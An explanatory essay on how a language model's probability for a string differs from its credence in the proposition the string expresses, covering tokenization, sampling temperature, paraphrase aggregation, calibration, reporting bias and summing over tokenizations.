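# Probability of a string versus credence in the proposition it expresses

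## Tokens, strings, propositions and credences

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it produces a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A credence, also a number from 0 to 1, is a degree of belief in a proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

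People who test language models often infer a model's confidence in a claim from the probabilities it assigns to words. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe this practice as common and its justification as unclear. The film example illustrates part of the difficulty. If a model gives the answer "David Fincher" a probability of 0.46, it does not necessarily have a credence of 0.46 that Fincher directed the film, because it could also express the same answer as "Fincher" or as a full sentence, each with its own probability.

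### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate prediction in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the phrase "So long and thanks for". A model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often with the space before it attached, and capitalizing a word can change its token. Most English words are a single token, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

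Suppose a user types "Who directed Fight Club?" Software joins the question to any standing instructions from the developer, and the combined text is the prompt. It then cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up an identifying number for each. The neural network converts those numbers into vectors, passes the vectors through its layers, and ends with one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

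$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for their four words. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to roughly 7.5. Dividing 3.32 by 7.5 gives the 0.44 for "all".

To generate text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text. For the *Fight Club* question, the first token might be "David" and the next "Fincher". The software stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

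### From tokens to a string

The probability of a longer stretch of text comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns "David" a probability of 0.60 after the question, and "Fincher" a probability of 0.90 after the question plus "David". The two-token sequence then has probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

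That 0.54 covers every answer that begins with "David Fincher", including "David Fincher, in 1999". To get the probability that the answer is exactly "David Fincher", we also multiply by the probability of the end marker. If that is 0.85 at that point, the complete answer has probability 0.54 × 0.85, or about 0.46. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out that without an end marker, the probabilities of sentences of each length sum to 1 separately, so there is one distribution for two-word sentences, another for three-word sentences, and so on. With the marker, the probabilities of answers of all lengths together sum to 1.

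Products of this kind shrink quickly as strings get longer. Using a simple model built from word counts in restaurant queries, Jurafsky and Martin calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food". Keeling and Street give the example of a fifty-word string whose probability is only about 0.000014, even though each word has a generous probability of 0.8. Computers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves (the natural logarithm of Keeling and Street's product is about −11.16). What follows holds for either method.

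### Temperature and sampling

The probabilities that govern the drawing of tokens need not be the ones that the network learned. Most systems let the user set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and moves probability towards the leading token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of four words from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1, the word "all" has a probability of 0.95. At 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal, ranging from 0.23 to 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

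Another common adjustment is truncation, which removes the least probable tokens. Each odd token has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that together they turn up often enough to spoil the text. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold $p$. With a threshold of 0.7, only "all" and "the" would remain in the example, since together they have 0.77. Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43, and those of "your" and "that" drop to zero.

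Both settings affect probabilities estimated by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Someone who drew a hundred next words at temperature 0.1 would see "all" about 95 times and might conclude that the model is nearly certain of it, although the network gives it a probability of only 0.44. Keeling and Street object that if a model has credences at all, they must lie in its weights (the numbers fixed by training), whereas the user chooses the temperature afterwards. They propose sampling at temperature 1, with top-p set to 1 so that no token is excluded.

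Temperature 1 is chosen because of how the network is trained. At each position in the training text, the training algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. These probabilities are typically computed at temperature 1 over the full vocabulary. Sampling under the same conditions therefore draws from the distribution that training shaped, and over many draws the frequency of each answer approaches its string probability.

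### Base models and post-trained models

How training affects a language model depends on which stages the model has gone through. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, producing a base model. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, then rewards correct responses. A model that has gone through at least one of these three stages is a post-trained model, and nearly every chatbot is one.

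A base model's probabilities are predictions of how a text would continue, and a question is not always followed by its answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That would be a sensible prediction on a web page full of such requests. Post-training makes answers far more probable, but it also changes what the probabilities represent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describe how training on human ratings moves next-token probabilities away from those learned from text and towards those that earn a higher reward, which may go to truthful responses but also to concise or elegant ones. Temperature 1 still gives a post-trained model's own distribution, but that distribution is no longer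 a forecast of text.

### Propositions and credences

A proposition is what a sentence expresses in a context. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", "*Fight Club* is a film by Fincher" and the French "Fincher a réalisé *Fight Club*" are three strings that, on an ordinary reading, express the same proposition, so they are either all true or all false. Context matters because a string such as "He directed it" expresses one proposition in a conversation about Fincher and another in a conversation about Hitchcock.

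Philosophers class credence among the belief-like attitudes, alongside belief, disbelief and certainty. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats "degree of confidence" as another name for it. A credence of 1 in a proposition is certainty that it is true, and a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false. Hofweber and colleagues add that a strongly held belief is harder to give up when new evidence arrives or when it conflicts with weaker beliefs. They also warn against confusing a credence with a belief about chances. Someone who believes with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France has a very firm belief about Paris.

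There is no agreement on what credences are. On the view that Keeling and Street call mentalist, they are real psychological states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. On the behaviourist view, common in economics, they are part of a mathematical summary of a person's choices. If those choices are consistent enough, the person can be described as maximising expected benefit relative to some set of credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean the mentalist kind, since they cite a model's answers and probabilities as evidence and say little about its choices.

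### Coherence and calibration

Most formal work on credence accepts probabilism, the view that credences should obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version of the axioms for sentences. In this version, no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if $A$ and $B$ are logically incompatible, the probability of "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of their probabilities.

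Tests of a model rely mostly on two consequences of the probability axioms. The first is that the probabilities of a set of propositions sum to 1 if exactly one of them must be true. For example, either Fincher alone directed *Fight Club*, Tarantino alone did, or neither of these is the case. The probabilities of these three propositions add because no two can be true together, and the total is 1 because one must be true. A credence of 0.8 in the proposition about Fincher therefore leaves a combined 0.2 for the other two.

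The second consequence is that a proposition is at most as probable as anything it entails. If $A$ entails $B$, then $B$ can be true in two incompatible ways, with $A$ or without it:

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \geq P(A)$$

"Fincher directed *Fight Club* and *Seven*" entails "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", so it cannot be more probable. Two propositions that entail each other must therefore be equally probable. This means that credences must not change when a proposition is reworded, although string probabilities often do.

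A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. Coherence concerns only how credences relate to one another, so a coherent forecaster can be wrong about nearly everything. For example, a forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the propositions given 80% credence are true, and likewise at every other level. Good calibration on one set of questions does not establish coherence, because the set may leave out questions that would expose a conflict. Someone whose 70% forecasts of rain come true 70% of the time might still answer 50% if asked for the chance of no rain, when coherence requires 30%.

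Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that answers every question correctly but assigns each answer a probability of 60% is accurate but badly calibrated. A language model's probabilities may be for single tokens or for the meanings of whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated for the meanings of answers.

### One answer in several wordings

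Return to the question "Who directed Fight Club?" and extend the invented numbers. A model might distribute its probability over complete answers like this:

| Complete answer | String probability |
|---|---|
| David Fincher | 0.46 |
| Fight Club was directed by David Fincher. | 0.20 |
| The director was David Fincher. | 0.08 |
| Fincher | 0.06 |
| David Fincher directed Fight Club. | 0.05 |
| David Lynch | 0.04 |
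| All other strings | 0.11 |

The first five rows all give the same answer, that Fincher directed the film, and their probabilities add up to 0.85. Some of the last row's probability belongs with them too, since that row includes rarer wordings such as "It was Fincher, I think". The most probable string has a probability of only 0.46, which, if taken as a credence, would mean the model is more inclined to doubt that answer than to believe it.

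A change of prompt can also move probability from one wording to another. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Under one prompt, the phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. Under another prompt with the same information, they have 0.20 and 0.40, so the more likely phrase changes but the total stays at 0.60. Dixon still adjusts this total to estimate the probability that the patient's case is urgent. A correction fitted to cases with known probabilities might lower it to 0.51.

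The 0.85 in the table therefore looks like a better candidate for a credence than the 0.46, and reaching it takes several steps. The first step is to get from the probabilities of token sequences to the probability of a string. The chain rule gives the probability of one token sequence, but a vocabulary that contains word parts usually allows several sequences to spell "Fincher", so the probability of the string is the sum over all of them.

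The next step is to group strings with the same meaning into classes, as with the first five rows. The string probabilities in each class add up to its class probability, which researchers use to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how far a model's answers differ in meaning. Going from a class of strings to a proposition then requires deciding what the class expresses when some answers are more detailed than others ("an American director" against "David Fincher"), or when one string could mean two things.

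The last step goes from a probability attached to a proposition to a degree of belief in it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's credence as hidden, since nobody can read it off the weights. The assumption behind this step, which the paper calls "sampling faithfulness", is that the model produces each meaning with a probability equal to its credence in that answer. Another method avoids having to sort free answers by meaning. It asks the model a yes-or-no question about the proposition and converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a credence by a rule, or bridge principle, of the kind that Keeling and Street and Hofweber and colleagues examine. Calibration and coherence then serve as tests of the resulting numbers, though the cause of a failure can be hard to identify. If the numbers from sampling break the probability axioms, the model's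 credences may be incoherent, or they may be coherent and the sampled answers may not reflect them.

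## Why a probable sentence is not the same as a probable truth

A sentence can be probable because writers often want to convey its message, or because most of those who convey that message choose the same words. The string probability combines the two:

$$P(s) = \sum_m P(s \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that the text conveys message $m$ at this point, and $P(s \mid m)$ is the probability of the wording $s$ given that message. The formula sums over messages because an ambiguous string can convey more than one.

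Suppose the prompt is "How much of our brains do we use?" It is a myth that people use only a tenth, but the myth has a stock phrase, while people who know better put the truth in many different ways. With invented numbers:

| Message | P(m) | Commonest wording | P(s given m) | P(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use nearly all of their brains | 0.6 | We use nearly all of our brains. | 0.2 | 0.12 |
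| People use a tenth of their brains | 0.3 | We only use 10% of our brains. | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The false sentence is one and a half times as probable as the true one, but adding up the probabilities of every wording of each message makes the true message twice as probable as the false one, at 0.6 against 0.3. Even so, 0.6 is only the probability that a text conveys the true message, and people do not convey everything they believe.

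### Grammar and message

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use a decomposition of this kind to work out what string probabilities reveal about grammar. They add a variable $g$, which is 1 if the writer puts the message into words grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

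If errors are rare and mostly small, a grammatical string has roughly the probability of its message. An ungrammatical string has roughly the probability of the nearest message, multiplied by a small factor for the error. A grammatical string with an unlikely message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical string with a likely one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon more often than several.

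Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of the framework on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, usually with nearly the same meaning. If the probabilities of both sentences depend on the same message, they should rise and fall together from pair to pair. They did, and the correlation generally weakened as the meanings within a pair became less similar. Differences in log probability within a pair should also track differences in how acceptable native speakers find the two sentences, because the effect of the shared message cancels out. They did in both languages, although the match clearly weakened for less similar pairs only in English.

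Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in matched pairs. In the English data, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, the grammatical sentence had the higher probability about 80% of the time.

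To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each "message" has exactly one grammatical wording. A message in this framework therefore includes the choice of wording, which a proposition does not. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages, though they describe the same event. The probability of either one does not give the probability of the proposition they share.

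The method of matched pairs doesn't carry over from grammar to truth either. It works for grammar because the two sentences share a message, whose probability cancels when they are compared. A true sentence and a false one have different messages, even when they share a form, as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" do. Comparing those two roughly cancels the effect of wording and leaves how much more often people convey one message than the other.

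### What goes without saying

People seldom state the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named the resulting mismatch between text and world "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Phrases such as "her eyes" appear 18 million times and phrases such as "her spleen" 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more, and partly to people writing about what interests their readers.

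The bias can make the rarer case the more probable one in text. Suppose 90% of the bananas that writers see are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 50% of the green ones. A writer who sees a banana then calls it yellow with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and green with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Writers therefore describe bananas as green almost three times as often as yellow, even though yellow ones are nine times as common.

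Language models can inherit this bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected human judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and found that models' colour probabilities matched the distribution in text more closely than they matched the human judgments. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models did much better when asked which colour most objects of a given kind have. For objects with a single typical colour, word counts from Google Books picked the right one 43.9% of the time, while PaLM-540B, a large Google model, reached 80.8% after seeing five examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what a word like "most" implies, or may have memorised longer passages that state the colour.

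Scale has not removed the bias everywhere. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models trained on captioned images. People write captions like "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The paper estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web dataset, describe where one thing is relative to another. Models trained on such captions did badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. Training on captions written under instructions to include the missing information did help. How much a string's probability understates an obvious truth therefore depends partly on whether the prompt or training text contains a reason to state it.

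### Longer strings

Adding words to a string lowers its probability, whatever the words mean. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) defines the prefix probability of some words as the probability that a string drawn from the model begins with them. Every string that begins "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, or Lynch did" also begins "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", so the longer opening cannot be more probable than the shorter one. But credence in the longer sentence should be at least as high as credence in the shorter one, because the shorter sentence entails the longer. If the added words are redundant, as in "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it was Fincher who did so", the credence should stay the same while the prefix probability drops.

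The probability of a complete string includes the probability of the end marker. "David Fincher" can therefore be a more probable complete answer than "David", since few people would stop after the first name. A long paraphrase is still usually less probable than a short one.

### Exclusive strings and compatible propositions

Complete strings exclude one another and their probabilities sum to 1, so two different strings cannot both have a probability of 0.99. Propositions need not exclude one another, so someone can have a credence of 0.99 both that Paris is in France and that seven is a prime number.

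Because the probabilities of all complete strings sum to 1, no threshold on string probability can separate truths from falsehoods. If a false sentence has a probability of 0.001, at most 1,000 complete strings can be at least that probable. Arithmetic alone has infinitely many true sentences, so almost all of them must be less probable than that false sentence.

The probability of an answer is closer to a credence when the possible answers exclude one another. If exactly one person directed *Fight Club*, credences about who directed it must sum to 1, as the probabilities of the answers do. But "Name a film that Fincher directed" has several correct answers. A model might answer "*Seven*" half the time and "*Fight Club*" half the time while being certain that he directed both. Reading 0.5 as its credence would wrongly suggest that the model had no idea whether he directed each film.

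Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, develop the contrast into a proof. Credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1. But if a model gives any probability to other strings, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1. Logical truths raise a similar problem. "It is not the case that snow is both white and not white" and "It is not the case that grass is both green and not green" both deserve a credence of 1, but only one string can have a probability of 1. Asher and Bhar add that a model must give different probabilities to some pairs of logically equivalent sentences.

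Comparing a sentence only with its negation solves part of the problem. If the two have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. But rewording the pair without changing its meaning could still give 0.6 and 0.4, the kind of conflict that coherence tests are designed to detect. Asher and Bhar propose treating negation as an operation that turns a probability $p$ into $1 - p$, rather than as another token.

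A long chain of reasoning can have a low probability even when the model is unlikely to make a mistake, because that probability belongs to one exact sequence of sentences. Twenty steps at 0.95 each, for instance, have a joint probability of 0.36, but the remaining 0.64 may go largely to other wordings of the same valid steps. The fact that the product falls with each step therefore doesn't show that a model must eventually make a mistake.

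### Text, events and responses

Even with exclusive answers and all their wordings added up, a probability can be an estimate of different things. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish estimating the distribution of text, estimating the distribution of events, and predicting a response. Their example is a biased coin. Say that it lands heads 60% of the time:

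- A model of text might complete "The coin landed on" with "heads" 80% of the time, because people write about heads more often than tails.
- A model of events would give heads a probability of 0.6.
- A model that tries to guess the next toss correctly should always answer "heads". It will then be right 60% of the time, whereas guessing heads on only 60% of tosses would make it right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

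A model could thus give "heads" a probability of 0.8, 0.6 or 1 while its credence in heads stays at 0.6.

According to Wagner and Abend, adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings gives a proper distribution over answers, but this matches the distribution of events only if the writers observed the outcome and always reported it faithfully. Otherwise it reflects what people say. If a tenth of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that reproduced their answers would tell about one user in ten that it is flat, possibly with complete confidence.

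Wagner and Abend conclude that many researchers are wrong to treat the probability of generating an answer as confidence in it. A model trained to give the best answer should give it every time, even when it is unsure, so poor calibration after such training is unsurprising. They think asking a model to state a probability in words is a better way to measure its confidence, though this method has its own biases.

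The argument describes the distribution that each training aim would produce if achieved perfectly, and real models may fall well short of that. It also allows that base models can be well calibrated for the meanings of answers. A page of quiz questions with answers comes close to the condition under which text and events agree, because its author knows the answers and states them. Training on such pages may help explain the calibration.

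### Entailment in sentence probabilities

String probabilities can contain information about propositions even when no single one of them is a credence. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove this for entailment. Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe, and a model that has learned the resulting distribution perfectly. Sentence $x$ then entails sentence $y$ exactly when a text is as likely to begin with $x$ followed by $y$ as with $x$ said twice:

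$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Let $x$ be "John has at least two cats" and $y$ be "John has at least one cat". Half the speakers believe that he has two cats, so at each step they choose among $x$, $y$ and stopping, with probability 1/3 each. The other half believe that he has one, so they choose between $y$ and stopping, with probability 1/2 each. Only the first group says $x$, so $p(xy)$ and $p(xx)$ are both ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18. Because they are equal, $x$ entails $y$ by the test, which is correct. $p(yx)$ is also 1/18, but $p(yy)$ is 1/18 + ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.18. These differ, so $y$ does not entail $x$.

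Real speakers do not pick truths at random, so Merrill and colleagues prove a second result for cooperative speakers, who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. With \$ marking the end of a text, the condition becomes:

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Roughly, for $x$ to entail $y$, $y$ must be as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. The proof assumes that listeners absorb everything they hear, so that repetition adds no information, and it requires accurate probabilities for very rare texts. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. In a later erratum, they noted that the test can also mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment.

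In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores detected entailment well above chance, and better language models generally did better. But on the broad collections, the relationship was the opposite of what the theory predicted, with entailed sentences more probable than expected. The predicted direction worked better only for some narrow cases, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

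The test probably came out reversed because people repeat themselves and summarize. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. Speakers who avoid redundancy should produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal. In either case, the sentence probabilities contained information about entailment, but using it correctly required reversing the test, which was derived from how people ought to speak.

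## One string, many token sequences

The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, always splits a given string in the same way, called the string's canonical tokenization. Researchers who report the probability of a sentence nearly always report the probability of that one token sequence. The probability of the string also includes the probabilities of all the other token sequences that spell it.

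### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. The algorithm builds a vocabulary from a large body of text:

1. Start with single characters as the only tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is large enough.

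The tokenizer keeps the list of merges. To split new text, it starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order the algorithm found them. This process is deterministic, so a string always gets the same tokens.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use a vocabulary of six tokens as an example: "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". Suppose the first merge joins "c" and "a", the second "a" and "b", and the third "ca" and "b". The tokenizer then turns the letters of "cab" into "ca" and "b", and those into the single token "cab". But the vocabulary also allows "ca" + "b", "c" + "ab" and "c" + "a" + "b". To get the probability of the string $s$, we add up the probabilities of all the sequences $t$ that spell it:

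$$P(s \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t \text{ spells } s} P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Statisticians call this marginalizing over tokenizations. Here is the sum for "cab" with invented numbers, assuming that the end marker has probability 1 once the three letters are complete:

| Token sequence | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ca + b | 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| c + ab | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
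| c + a + b | 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.05 | 0.00002 |

The string has a probability of 0.02032, and the canonical tokenization accounts for 98.4% of it.

### Estimating the sum

The probabilities of four sequences are easy to add up, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the string. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, calculate that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 allows more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations of their abstract. A computer could still add up the probabilities quickly if each token's probability depended only on the token before it, because it could represent all the tokenizations in a compact graph and reuse partial sums. In a language model, however, each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so two sequences that reach the same point in the string by different splits need separate calculations from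 there on.

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. They turn a formula into a string that contains "abc" once for every variable. The vocabulary allows "abc" to be split only as "a" + "bc", which stands for true, or "ab" + "c", which stands for false. A run of "d"s follows, one for each condition in the formula, and an invented model makes a "d" probable only if the earlier splits satisfy its condition. Summing over tokenizations then amounts to counting the formula's solutions. The proof concerns the worst case, and the exact sum is often feasible to compute for short strings.

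For longer strings, researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw token sequences from a convenient distribution, the proposal, and correct for how often the proposal produces each one. Geh and colleagues use a proposal that looks one token ahead. For "cab", it works as follows:

1. Keep only the tokens that fit the start of the string. These are "cab", "ca" and "c", with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Rescale them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and draw one.
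2. Continue in the same way until the string is complete. After "ca", only "b" fits, so its rescaled probability is 1. After "c", the tokens "a" and "ab" fit, with rescaled probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Multiply the rescaled probabilities along the way. The product, $Q(t)$, is the chance of drawing this sequence. For "ca" + "b" it is 0.25.
4. Divide the model's probability for the sequence by $Q(t)$. This gives 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 for "cab" and 0.0002 / 0.25 = 0.0008 for "ca" + "b".
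5. Repeat $N$ times and take the average:

$$P(s) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(t^{(i)})}{Q(t^{(i)})}$$

Suppose four draws produce "cab" twice, "ca" + "b" once and "c" + "a" + "b" once. The results are 0.04, 0.04, 0.0008 and 0.0001, which average 0.0202, close to the true 0.0203. Over many draws the average converges on the true value, because a sequence that the proposal draws too often counts for proportionally less. But one time in sixteen, four draws will miss "cab" altogether, and the estimate will be far too low, at most 0.002. Geh and colleagues saw the same effect with real models, where the estimates furthest from the canonical probability came from samples without the canonical tokenization.

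A better proposal reduces this variation. Chirkova and colleagues split the text into blocks, roughly words, and use the model to score up to 128 tokenizations of each block before drawing one. If they treated the whole string as one block and scored every tokenization, a single draw would give the exact answer, but that would take as much work as computing the sum.

### How much probability the other sequences have

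Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued for summing over a string's tokenizations. They reasoned that a tokenizer can split a word badly, and that a score based on that split alone mixes the tokenizer's failings with the model's. They trained English and German models on news and sampled 128 tokenizations of each test document. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. On English news from outside the training data, summing lowered perplexity only from 22.62 to 22.56 at best. On abstracts of scientific papers, which differ more from the training data, it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9%.

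Those models used a tokenizer that assigns its own probabilities to different splits, which made the tokenizer a natural proposal distribution, but byte-pair encoding has no such probabilities. Chirkova and colleagues designed their method to work with any tokenizer and applied it to a small version of GPT-2 and to BLOOM, an open model for 45 languages. Summing over splits usually improved a text's log-likelihood by less than 0.5%. The gap was 0.1% for BLOOM on French, 1.3% for BLOOM on Basque, and 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words seem to account for much of the gap. In Wikipedia articles, the sampling procedure chose the canonical split with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of blocks, but below one half for words such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

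A 0.5% gap in log-likelihood corresponds to a larger ratio of probabilities as the string gets longer. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. Over 1,000 characters, that adds up to 5 bits, so the string is 32 times as probable as its canonical tokenization. Over the 13 characters of "David Fincher", the factor is only about 1.05, which would raise the 0.46 in the *Fight Club* example to 0.48. The correction is probably even smaller for short answers in common words, since rare words raise the average.

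Geh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2, Google's Gemma and the small model Mamba. The estimated sum was not meaningfully higher than the canonical probability in any of their tests. However, they found large exceptions among single words. When Gemma produces " tongueless", the canonical split " tong" + "uel" + "ess" has 47% of the string's probability, and the more sensible " tongue" + "less" has 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", which looks made up, the canonical split has 0.04%, and another split has more than 99%.

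The non-canonical tokenizations also contained information about which answers were right. Geh and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and picked the answer with the highest estimated sum over tokenizations instead of the highest canonical probability. On a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.1% for Llama 2 and from 16.6% to 22.3% for Mamba, though Mamba's accuracy fell slightly on another test. But these gains appeared with small samples, before the estimates had settled near the canonical probability. They came from giving non-canonical tokenizations more weight than the model does, so they are not evidence that the exact sum would pick better answers.

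Researchers disagree about whether noncanonical token sequences should count. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, object to scoring models on them because the training text contains only canonical tokenizations. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would give noncanonical sequences zero probability, so a string's probability would equal that of its canonical tokenization. Real models give noncanonical sequences some probability, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that ruling them out can make the canonical sequences more probable.

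Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) take the opposite side in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. A model sometimes generates non-canonical sequences, so leaving them out misstates the probability of the text it produces. Counting them significantly raised the probability that four recent models assigned to a passage from Wikipedia. The full sum is the relevant quantity for anyone who estimates probabilities by asking a question many times and counting the answers, because answers with the same text are counted together whichever tokens the model used.

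### Prompts that end inside a token

Tokenization can cause much larger errors where the prompt meets the answer. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98 as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" dropped to 0.0000005, and the most probable continuation began "ills of the world".

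This happens because " one", with its space, is a single token in the training text, so a separate space token followed by "one" almost never occurs. The added space is therefore strong evidence against the obvious next word. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem or the partial token problem. It affects any measurement of an answer's probability after a prompt that ends with a space, such as "The director was ".

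Phan and colleagues use a two-letter language to show that more training can't fix this. In this language, the letter after an A is another A 70% of the time and a B 30% of the time. The tokenizer has the tokens "AA", "A" and "B", and always takes the longest one that fits. After the prompt "A", the next letter should be B with probability 0.3. But the tokenizer produces the token "A" only when a B follows, because otherwise it would have used "AA". A perfectly trained model therefore gives B a probability of 1.

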